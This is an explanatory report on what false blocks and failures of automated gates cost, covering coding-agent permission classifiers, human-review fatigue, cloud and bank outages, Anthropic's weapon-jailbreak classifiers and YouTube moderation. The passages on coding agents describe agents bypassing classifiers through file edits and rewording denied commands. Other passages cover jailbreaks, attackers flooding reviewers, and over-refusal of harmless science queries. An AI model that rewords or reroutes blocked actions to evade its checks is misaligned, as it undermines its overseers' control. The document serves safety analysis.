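Real agents fall between the two. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot, it found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At those rates, the average time lost to a false block in the example is about 26 minutes, and the threshold is 1.1%. Nearly all of that time comes from the three denials where the agent waits for a person, so faster retries would hardly change the average. Recovering from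 six denials in seven would cut it to about 9 minutes.

OpenAI's figure covers both correct and false denials, and agents may recover less often from the false ones. An agent that proposes a reckless command often has a safer one available, but an agent that proposes the only command that does the job may have no alternative. What happens after a block also depends on the agent's design, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared Claude Code with Qwen Code.

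An agent needs the reason for a block in order to try something different. Caper, the trial-run gate that Wu and colleagues built, names the boundary or the harmful effect, leaves out any secret values, and tells the agent not to retry the same operation in a different wrapper. In most sessions, Claude Code gives only the name of the rule that the action broke, according to *permission modes*, Anthropic's guide to the program's settings. A reason can also help an agent get around the gate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, observes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a denial. The next path may be one that the gate does not check, like the file edits that bypassed auto mode's classifier in Ji and colleagues' test.

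### Limits on repeated denials

Every new attempt also gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If the gate misses a share m of harmful actions and its errors on successive attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on overeager actions, this is 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and nearly 98% for twenty. Attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the real increase should be smaller, but an agent that keeps rewording a harmful command will improve its chances.

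Both companies therefore limit how many denials an agent can receive before it is interrupted. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users cannot change either number. According to OpenAI, Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews, and any other result resets the consecutive count. In both products, the second limit catches an agent that mixes refused actions with acceptable ones. Codex still allows denials to continue indefinitely if they are spread out, since an agent denied at every sixth review never has more than nine in fifty. Claude Code counts blocks over the whole session, so even infrequent ones can eventually reach the limit.

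Isolated false blocks should seldom trigger these limits. At auto mode's published false-block rate of 0.4%, three particular harmless actions in a row have about a 1 in 16 million chance of all being blocked if errors are independent, and reaching twenty false blocks takes 5,000 checked actions on average. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a common cause. The agent may be pursuing something dangerous, but Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems. For example, it may block every upload to a company's own storage server because it does not recognise the server.

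When Claude Code reaches a limit on blocks, it returns to asking the user, and approving the pending action switches auto mode back on. The quickest way back to uninterrupted work is therefore to approve an action just after the gate has blocked several. In March 2026, Anthropic described ending unattended runs at the limit, since there is no user to ask. According to its later documentation, the refused action does not run but the agent keeps working, unless the operator has supplied another way to request permission. This prevents a cluster of false blocks from ending a long job, but it also lets a persistent agent keep trying.

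### Overruling a refusal

In Codex, a user who sees a false block can select it from a list of up to ten recent denials and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent still checks the retry. It takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. The approval gives the reviewer the evidence it most often lacks, which is what the user wants.

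Claude Code also lets users approve a blocked action from a list or by telling the agent in conversation. An approval given in conversation must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite shared history, because it does not name the branch. Anthropic has specified that the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To carry out one of these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

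Overrides also help an operator count false blocks, which otherwise leave little evidence. OpenAI tracks overrides for this purpose. The count will be too low because many users will let the agent find another way to do the task without looking at the denial. An override can also be a mistake, so not every override indicates a false block.

### A third verdict

A gate can also treat a case as "unsure" and pass it to a person, which is called escalation. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. Under his reject rule, a gate should escalate when a review costs less than the better of the two automatic decisions:

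C_review < the smaller of p × C_allow and (1 − p) × C_block.

Suppose a review takes one minute, a false block wastes 10 minutes and a false allowance wastes 10,000. If a deletion has a 0.5% probability of being harmful, allowing it wastes 50 minutes on average and blocking it wastes almost 10. Asking a reviewer who is always right takes only one minute. On these figures, the gate should allow cases with a probability of harm below 0.01%, block those above 90% and send the rest to the reviewer.

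If the reviewer stops only a share d of harmful actions but never refuses a harmless one, the expected cost of asking rises to C_review + p × (1 − d) × C_allow. With d at 90%, asking about the deletion has an expected cost of 6 minutes, still less than blocking it. But the highest p at which asking is better than blocking falls from 90% to about 0.9%. Above that limit, blocking every case has a lower expected cost because the reviewer would approve one in ten harmful actions.

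Reviewers also have limited time. If more cases qualify for review than one person can handle, the gate should send those where a review saves the most. With the 90% reviewer, asking saves about 8 minutes when the probability of harm is 0.1%, where blocking and allowing have about the same expected loss, but only 4 minutes at 0.5%. The gate can select these cases by counting each review as longer than it is, until the reviewer can keep up. Counting a review as 5 minutes instead of one narrows the range of probabilities at which the gate asks from 0.011%–0.89% to about 0.06%–0.5%.

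A long queue may also make the reviewer less reliable. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything is escalated |
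|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything to a human reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than letting the gate alone decide roughly a third of the cases. Turan says this result follows from the reviewer fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure in people. The optimal shares are also specific to a set in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. In ordinary traffic, where nearly every request is harmless, escalating a far smaller share would exhaust the same reviewer.

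An attacker can tire the reviewer deliberately. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time after only 50 harmless ones. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Turan notes that flooding analysts with alerts is an established attack in security operations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers expect similar attacks on people who supervise agents, including harmless-looking summaries that exploit a reviewer's trust in the machine.

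### The planted-command study

To test how reliably human reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the displayed text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

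Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or the testers could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943, raising the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 if their errors had been independent. Some commands may have looked less alarming to both.

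Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce this decline, but it might also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, if people who click quickly get through more of them. Fatigue can explain only part of the poor result, and fewer prompts alone would not have fixed it, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

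In the deletion example, a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions is worth asking only when the probability of harm is between about 0.07% and 0.10%. A reviewer who stops 5% is never worth asking, because at any probability of harm, either allowing or blocking the action directly has a lower expected loss.

The study has serious limits. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have taken less care than someone working on a live database. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic also gave no false-block rate for the classifier in this test, and a gate that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% rate it published in March came from different actions and an earlier classifier. Willison agreed that people who must keep clicking "OK" will not make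 safe decisions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode.

The reviewers in the comparison were also ordinary ones, and careful reviewers may do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Some of its customers do so, according to a company article, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at Gusto, for example, normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when a session can alter live infrastructure.

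Evidence from outside the company also suggests inattention, though it doesn't measure how detection falls as prompts accumulate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, so it cannot show whether their approvals were wrong. The paper also cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when busy, which are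 consistent with the control-room studies that Axelsson cited.

### When people remove the gate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a perfect reviewer might approve even more, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence is that many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some of these may run on isolated machines, where skipping checks is more reasonable. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, typically by permitting every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter.

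OpenAI found the same Python rules among its own users. Trębacz and colleagues also found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself with its checks switched off, which made every other rule in the file pointless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to problems users reported. Of 290 reports about agents and files, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often people bypass checks without harm.

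An operator can therefore choose the wrong gate by looking only at sessions in which the gate is switched on. Suppose a strict gate misses 5% of harmful actions but annoys users so much that they bypass it in 25% of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, 25% + 75% × 5%, or about 29%, of them go through. A more lenient gate that misses 17%, but that users bypass in only 5% of sessions, lets through about 21%. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off checks altogether.

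Habitual approvals can also corrupt the data that operators use to tune a gate. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that learns from past approvals could wrongly count these as signs of trust and prompt users even less often.

### Fewer and larger questions

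Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to a question that covers a whole piece of work, although the two rates are not directly comparable. Users may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes a clumsy approach, rather than because it seems unsafe, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. To find out whether plan review catches more danger, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts.

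Few products ask a person to approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that ask for approval while an agent runs and found that most ask about single commands or calls. The coding agent Devin asks once about its plan and again about the finished code. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, an example in the Singapore Consensus, can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person who changes the details of the action before it runs. The second option takes longer, but the person has to consider what the action does.

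Using a classifier to select which actions need human approval can also reduce the number of requests. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built a gate that sent each action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, the gate automatically approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. A more selective classifier could make the queue far shorter. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier has auto mode's published error rates, about 1 in 49 requests to the reviewer would be for a harmful action, compared with 1 in 10,000 if every action needed approval. The reviewer would not see the 17% of harmful actions that the classifier misses.

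## What has it cost when a gate itself broke down?

The error rates measured so far come from working gates. A broken gate can treat every case the same way until somebody repairs it. Breakdowns at Google and Cloudflare stopped huge amounts of harmless traffic, while breakdowns at two banks let customers withdraw money they did not have.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. Its Service Control program checks each request, including whether the sender has permission and is within its usage quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check. The code crashed when it read a policy record with blank fields, but Google didn't discover this during the region-by-region rollout because no record had yet triggered the crash.

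Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full account of the failure. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the record, restarted and crashed again. Running separate copies of Service Control in each region gave no protection because they all had the same code and read the same record.

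Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours and affected more than 70 Cloud products, as well as ten office products such as Gmail, Drive and Meet. Most regions recovered within two hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives a duration of 7 hours and 27 minutes, which includes the slow recovery of some products after the main fault had ended.

Google blames missing error handling, meaning that its programmers had not specified what should happen to a request if the quota check failed. Requests could not get approval without a working Service Control, so an ordinary crash blocked them, although nobody had chosen this failure mode.

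The gate may have actually refused some requests. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, found that its tests of Spotify returned "unauthorized" errors throughout the outage, while tests of Fitbit returned both timeouts and "service unavailable" errors. ThousandEyes inferred that some copies of Service Control did not crash on the blank fields and took them to mean that the user had no permissions. Google's account mentions only crashes.

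Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The new check had an off switch, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere, in effect making the quota check fail open by hand. In the largest regions, however, the restarting copies of Service Control queried the database at once and overloaded it, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

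Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when one check fails. Failing open is easy to justify for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers temporarily exceed their computing limits. If the permission check failed open, strangers might be able to read customers' files. Google's published plan does not distinguish between quota and permission checks, but splitting Service Control would allow each check to have its own failure mode.

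### One bad file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and screens it on the way. One of its evaluators gives each request a bot score, and a low score means the sender is probably a program. Website owners can write rules that block low-scoring requests. The model that assigns the scores uses a file of traits to look for, and Cloudflare updates this file every few minutes because bots change their tactics.

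On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy, the program that passes requests along, to a newer one. The newer proxy stopped with an unhandled error and showed visitors an error page. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites with bot rules turned away large numbers of real people. Websites on the older proxy that did not use the scores were unaffected.

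The older proxy produced a number that the customers' rules processed as a real score. It therefore failed neither open nor closed, and the outcome depended on rules written for a working evaluator. Filling in a missing score with the highest possible concern creates the same problem, except that Cloudflare's scale runs the other way. If the proxy had marked the score as missing, each customer could have decided in advance what to do. The fault was probably also harder for those customers to notice, because their websites showed no Cloudflare error.

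One product, Cloudflare's email filter, failed open that day. It lost access to a list of internet addresses with bad reputations and became worse at detecting spam, but it kept processing mail. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

An automated test detected the main fault within 3 minutes of the first errors, but Cloudflare took almost three hours to stop the bad files from spreading. At first, the database alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. Some engineers wrongly suspected an attack. People who think they are under attack have good reason to leave their checks on, even when a check is causing the outage. Most traffic recovered at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and the remaining services by 17:06.

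### Locked out by the broken gate

A broken gate can also block the people trying to work around it. The login page for Cloudflare's customer dashboard used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that tests whether a visitor is human. When Turnstile failed, most customers could not log in to change their settings. Google's public status page depended on the infrastructure that failed in June, and Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed with it.

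When one company's gate breaks, it can disable another company's gate. Persona checks people's identities for other businesses. Its *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists identity verification among the services that the Google outage affected. A business that requires this check before opening an account must decide what to do when it gets no result, even though its own software is working.

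Cloudflare's engineers reach their internal systems through the company's own security products, so a network-wide failure could keep them from making repairs. The company has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare had a second large outage on 5 December 2025. The company was changing its firewall to protect websites against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch that takes effect across the network within seconds.

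The older proxy skipped the test rules as intended, but crashed when it tried to read their results, which didn't exist. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. An automated alert came 3 minutes after the change, and engineers ended the outage after about 25 minutes by reversing the change. The newer proxy, which had stopped with errors in November, handled this case correctly.

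Google had used an off switch to end its outage in June, but Cloudflare's off switch caused an outage because nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. An operator who relies on a switch to bypass a broken check needs to test the switch on every kind of check it might have to disable.

After the December outage, Cloudflare said it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would instead return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

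Failing open in December would have kept websites up, but if requests had skipped the firewall altogether, attackers could have exploited the React vulnerability in the same week it became public. Continuing with the previous rules would have avoided both the outage and this exposure.

Cloudflare described the completed reforms in 2026. Its systems now use the last good configuration where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". Where they cannot, its teams have chosen case by case to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot evaluator would now reject an unreadable file and keep the old one, or let traffic through if the old one were missing.

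Cloudflare now also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. By its own assessment, this work would have prevented both outages.

### An AI safety filter that failed closed

Google Cloud (2026) reported a similar failure in the safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini language models. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change caused some requests to disrupt the service, which then lost capacity. Business customers using any Gemini model through Google's cloud platform could receive errors that normally mean a system is overloaded. The incident lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes, and automated monitoring took 17 minutes to alert engineers.

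The models had not failed, but customers could not use them reliably without the filter. Google has not said whether it chose to refuse requests in this situation. Refusing might be right for a request about making a weapon, but it also stopped Google's own customer-support assistant. Engineers restored the service by reversing the change and adding capacity.

### Two banks that let too much money out

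A bank's balance check is a gate on withdrawals. On 15 August 2023, Bank of Ireland's app and website stopped working properly. The Law Society of Ireland's *BoI services working again after outage* (2023) notes that cards and cash machines reportedly stayed in service, which allowed some people to withdraw more than they had. DW's *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (2023) reports excess withdrawals of up to €1,000. Others transferred money they did not have into accounts elsewhere, such as at the payment company Revolut, and withdrew it there.

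The balance check did not stop these transactions, but it is unclear whether it failed or the bank's systems bypassed it. The cause was still unknown the next day, according to The Irish Times' *What happens to people who withdrew money* (2023). By then, word had spread on social media, long queues had formed at cash machines and police had gone to some of them.

The bank treated the excess as an overdraft that customers had to repay, and warned that long-unpaid debts could damage their credit ratings. It gave them time to pay without interest. In April 2024, a spokesman said the "vast majority" had repaid, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland working to resolve online and mobile banking outage* (2024). The bank did not disclose the total.

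The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, the country's largest bank, published much more detail about its failure. For about five hours on the night of 15 March 2024, customers could withdraw or transfer more than their balances. Shega's *The Commercial Bank of Ethiopia heist in figures* (2024) reports 238,000 transactions from 25,761 accounts. The total was 801.4 million birr, or about $14 million, although early reports had put it at $40 million, according to VOA's *Commercial Bank of Ethiopia Recovers Money Lost in Glitch* (2024). The bank later attributed the failure to a computer system upgrade, but this does not explain what happened to the balance check.

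The bank recovered most of the money. Addis Standard reports that within a day it took back 44.6 million birr from 10,727 customers who had enough funds. By 26 March it had recovered 623 million birr, or 78% of the total. It later claimed to have recovered 99.13%, leaving about 7 million birr outstanding, according to WardheerNews' *Ethiopia’s state owned commercial bank says it has recovered over 99 percent*.

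Some customers also lost privacy when the bank published the names and photographs of people who it said had not returned the money. JURIST's *Rights groups urge Commercial Bank of Ethiopia to halt public shaming campaign* (2024) describes an open letter in which Access Now and the Center for Advancement of Rights and Democracy called on the bank to stop. If the bank listed anyone by mistake, correcting their account would not have undone the harm.

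### Allowing payments up to a limit

Card networks normally ask the bank that issued a card to approve each payment. If the bank does not answer in time, the network can decide on its behalf, using limits the bank set beforehand, which may cap each payment and the total for each card. This is called stand-in processing. The network later tells the bank what it approved. Without a balance check, some customers will overspend, but the rest can still buy food or fuel during an outage.

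Bank of Ireland's €1,000 ceiling looks like a limit of this kind, but this is a guess because the cause is unclear. At the Ethiopian bank, the average account took about 31,000 birr in nine transactions, and the largest single amount was 304,000 birr. A cap of 5,000 birr on each account's total would have limited the same 25,761 accounts to 129 million birr, about 16% of the actual sum.

A limit that makes sense when an outage begins may be too high once people hear about the outage. In the example based on Elkan's figures, the sensible limit was about $580 when 5% of payments were fraudulent, but it falls to about $65 if that share rises to 20%. Customers at the two banks hadn't caused the failures, but they could exploit them, so the usual base rate was no longer a good guide.

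The limit also depends on how much of each bad payment the bank eventually recovers. In the 20% case, recovering 90% would raise the limit from $65 to about $3,000. This is why banks can be fairly generous with known customers.

### Who paid, and how soon anyone noticed

| Breakdown | First noticed | Main disruption | Who bore the loss | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 (blocked) | Within 2 minutes | 3 hours | Customers and their users | Users could retry, but not recover the lost time |
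| Cloudflare, November 2025 (blocked) | Within 3 minutes | About 3 hours | Websites and their visitors | As above |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 (blocked) | Within 3 minutes | 25 minutes | Websites and their visitors | As above |
| Gemini filter, February 2026 (blocked) | After 17 minutes | About 2 hours | Businesses using the models | As above |
| Bank of Ireland, August 2023 (allowed) | The same day | A few hours | Mostly customers, as debts | Mostly, through repayment |
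| Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, March 2024 (allowed) | Within 5 hours | About 5 hours | The bank at first, then customers | Over 99%, by the bank's account |

In these cases, wrongful allowances were easier to put right than wrongful blocks, the reverse of what is usually expected, because the banks had a record of who owed them money, while nobody had a list of the purchases that people gave up on. During the Google outage, Ventrata warned that customers' online orders and payments might not go through. *Incident Review* (2025), from the software-hosting company GitLab, rated the same outage at the company's highest severity level and put GitLab's own disruption at 2 hours and 56 minutes. Neither Google nor Cloudflare put a figure on what its customers lost, so those losses can't be compared with the $14 million in Ethiopia.

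Failures that block traffic also tend to be noticed sooner, because error pages trigger alarms and blocked users complain. A withdrawal that should have been refused looks like a successful transaction, and customers who benefit have little reason to report it; in Ireland, they told one another instead.

### Why these cases cannot give failure rates

Six well-known breakdowns do not show how often gates fail, or whether they more often fail open or closed. Companies publish detailed reports when an outage is too large to ignore. A smaller failure occurred on 3 December 2025, two days before Cloudflare's second outage, when Cloudflare's bot evaluator wrongly gave some traffic a score of 1 and customers' rules blocked it. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), a copy of the status notice, classes the problem as minor and shows a fix in place within half an hour. Most of the people blocked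 probably never knew why. Ireland's central bank investigated Bank of Ireland's failure but said it could not release confidential supervisory information.

Brief failures are especially likely to go unrecorded when a gate fails open. Suppose a gate handles 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and one of its checks fails for a minute. If the gate fails closed, it blocks about 694 harmless cases, and some of those people will probably complain. If it fails open, it lets a harmful case through in only about one of every 15 failures. The other 14 harm no one, so the operator may never find out that the check was down.

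An operator can measure the rate for its own gate by logging every failed check, how long the failure lasted, how many cases arrived and what the gate did with them. An annual average can still mislead. Three hours is about 0.03% of a year, so a gate that blocked everything for that long would add far fewer false blocks over the year than the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode in normal use. But a developer can usually try another command when auto mode wrongly blocks one, whereas an outage leaves all of a gate's customers stuck at the same time.

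## What have wrong verdicts cost users, claimants and platforms?

Unlike an outage, which ends when engineers repair the gate, a working gate's mistakes continue at whatever rate its operator has accepted. These mistakes are easiest to study when the operator makes the gate stricter or looser, because the rates of false blocks and false allowances should both change. Anthropic has made such changes to the filters on its chatbot's answers, YouTube and Meta to the removal of posts, and the Indian state of Jharkhand to identity checks for food rations.

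### Refusing dangerous questions

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The models usually refuse such requests, so attackers look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to comply. *Exstill* (2026) describes Anthropic's first system, in which one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

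*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, a two-stage cascade. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already produced the numbers it needs. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the gate then decides on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on a month of live traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a gate's verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second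 stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

The probe scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), and a single score above the threshold triggers action. This applies the maximum rule thousands of times to one answer, so random high scores would soon cause false alarms. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over recent tokens, which reduces the effect of one alarming word in a harmless chemistry lesson.

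The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% come from different models and different traffic, so the nearly eightfold drop doesn't reliably measure the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of live queries. They also paid testers to attack each system with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

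| System | Computing, compared with the earlier design | Live queries refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

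The clearest gain is in computing. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the computing a model needs, the newer one, at 3.5% of that extra computing, adds about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates, according to *Exstill*. Refusals fell by about a third, but the version Anthropic chose for production refuses slightly more than the two designs it tried in between.

The improvement in protection is less certain because testers found so few high-risk attacks. If the first and last systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in the last one's favour would still occur about 15% of the time. No tester got the last system to answer all eight questions in that much detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. The paid testers also failed against the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated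 tools.

An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

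### Which users get refused

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that were refused and do not say how many of those were harmless, but *Exstill* describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Most of the refused queries probably were harmless. If 1 query in 10,000 sought help with a weapon and the classifier caught 90% of those, fewer than a fifth of the refusals would be correct, and the false-block rate would be about 0.04%.

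An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show who is refused. A microbiologist may ask questions every day that resemble a weapon-maker's, while people asking for recipes or cover letters hardly ever will. If 1 query in 200 concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those queries, a classifier that refused only 0.05% of queries overall would refuse 10% of them. Cunningham and colleagues give no rate for scientists, but they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

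For many of these tests, Anthropic set the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This resembles Neyman and Pearson's method, but caps false blocks instead of false allowances. Such a cap makes sense when a company can count refusals but has no good estimate of the harm from a weapon. But it doesn't protect any one profession unless the company sets a separate cap for that profession's questions.

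A false block denies the user an answer, while a false allowance could harm thousands of strangers. Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic but tested protection with paid testers, so nobody knows how many real attackers the classifiers have stopped. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifiers refuse 500 queries per million. If 1 query in 10 million would otherwise have produced serious help with a weapon, that is about 5,000 refusals for each such query stopped. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent help with a mass-casualty weapon, though few would accept it to prevent a rude joke.

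Speed also affects both errors. OpenAI has a comparable system that reasons about whether content is safe, and *Exstill* reports that it sometimes runs in parallel with the answer. This reduces delay, but users may see some harmful text before the verdict arrives.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses a cascade too. Software flags videos that may break the rules, and people review them. In 2020, the pandemic sent many reviewers home, and YouTube lost much of its review capacity. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle or let software remove videos without review. YouTube knew that the second option would remove many harmless videos, because reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in an ordinary quarter. It chose that option and accepted lower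 accuracy, particularly in child safety and violent extremism.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, roughly double the number in the first quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* also give figures for the increase.

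| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals against any removal | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals grew about as fast as removals, so uploaders contested a similar share of removals, just under 3%. They were right twice as often, which suggests that the share of mistaken removals rose substantially.

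The number of harmless videos YouTube removed is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstatements are about 1.4% of removals, though this percentage is approximate because, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* notes, some reinstatements relate to removals in an earlier quarter. If the videos nobody appealed were harmless as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.7 million. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some uploaders of harmless videos will have given up or never noticed the removal.

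YouTube also reduced the harm from each wrongful removal. It normally gives a channel a "strike", a penalty on its record, when it removes a video. In 2020 it withheld strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned more staff to appeals. Under the cost rule, a smaller C_block justifies a lower threshold, so these changes made the stricter policy easier to defend.

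YouTube's post gives no figures for how often people watched harmful videos before and after the change. Google (2022) later published a suitable measure, putting the share of YouTube views that went to rule-breaking videos at 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2022. Without comparable figures for early 2020, nobody can tell whether the extra removals, which hurt uploaders of harmless videos, spared viewers a great deal of harmful material or mostly took down videos that few people would have seen.

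### Meta asks for more certainty

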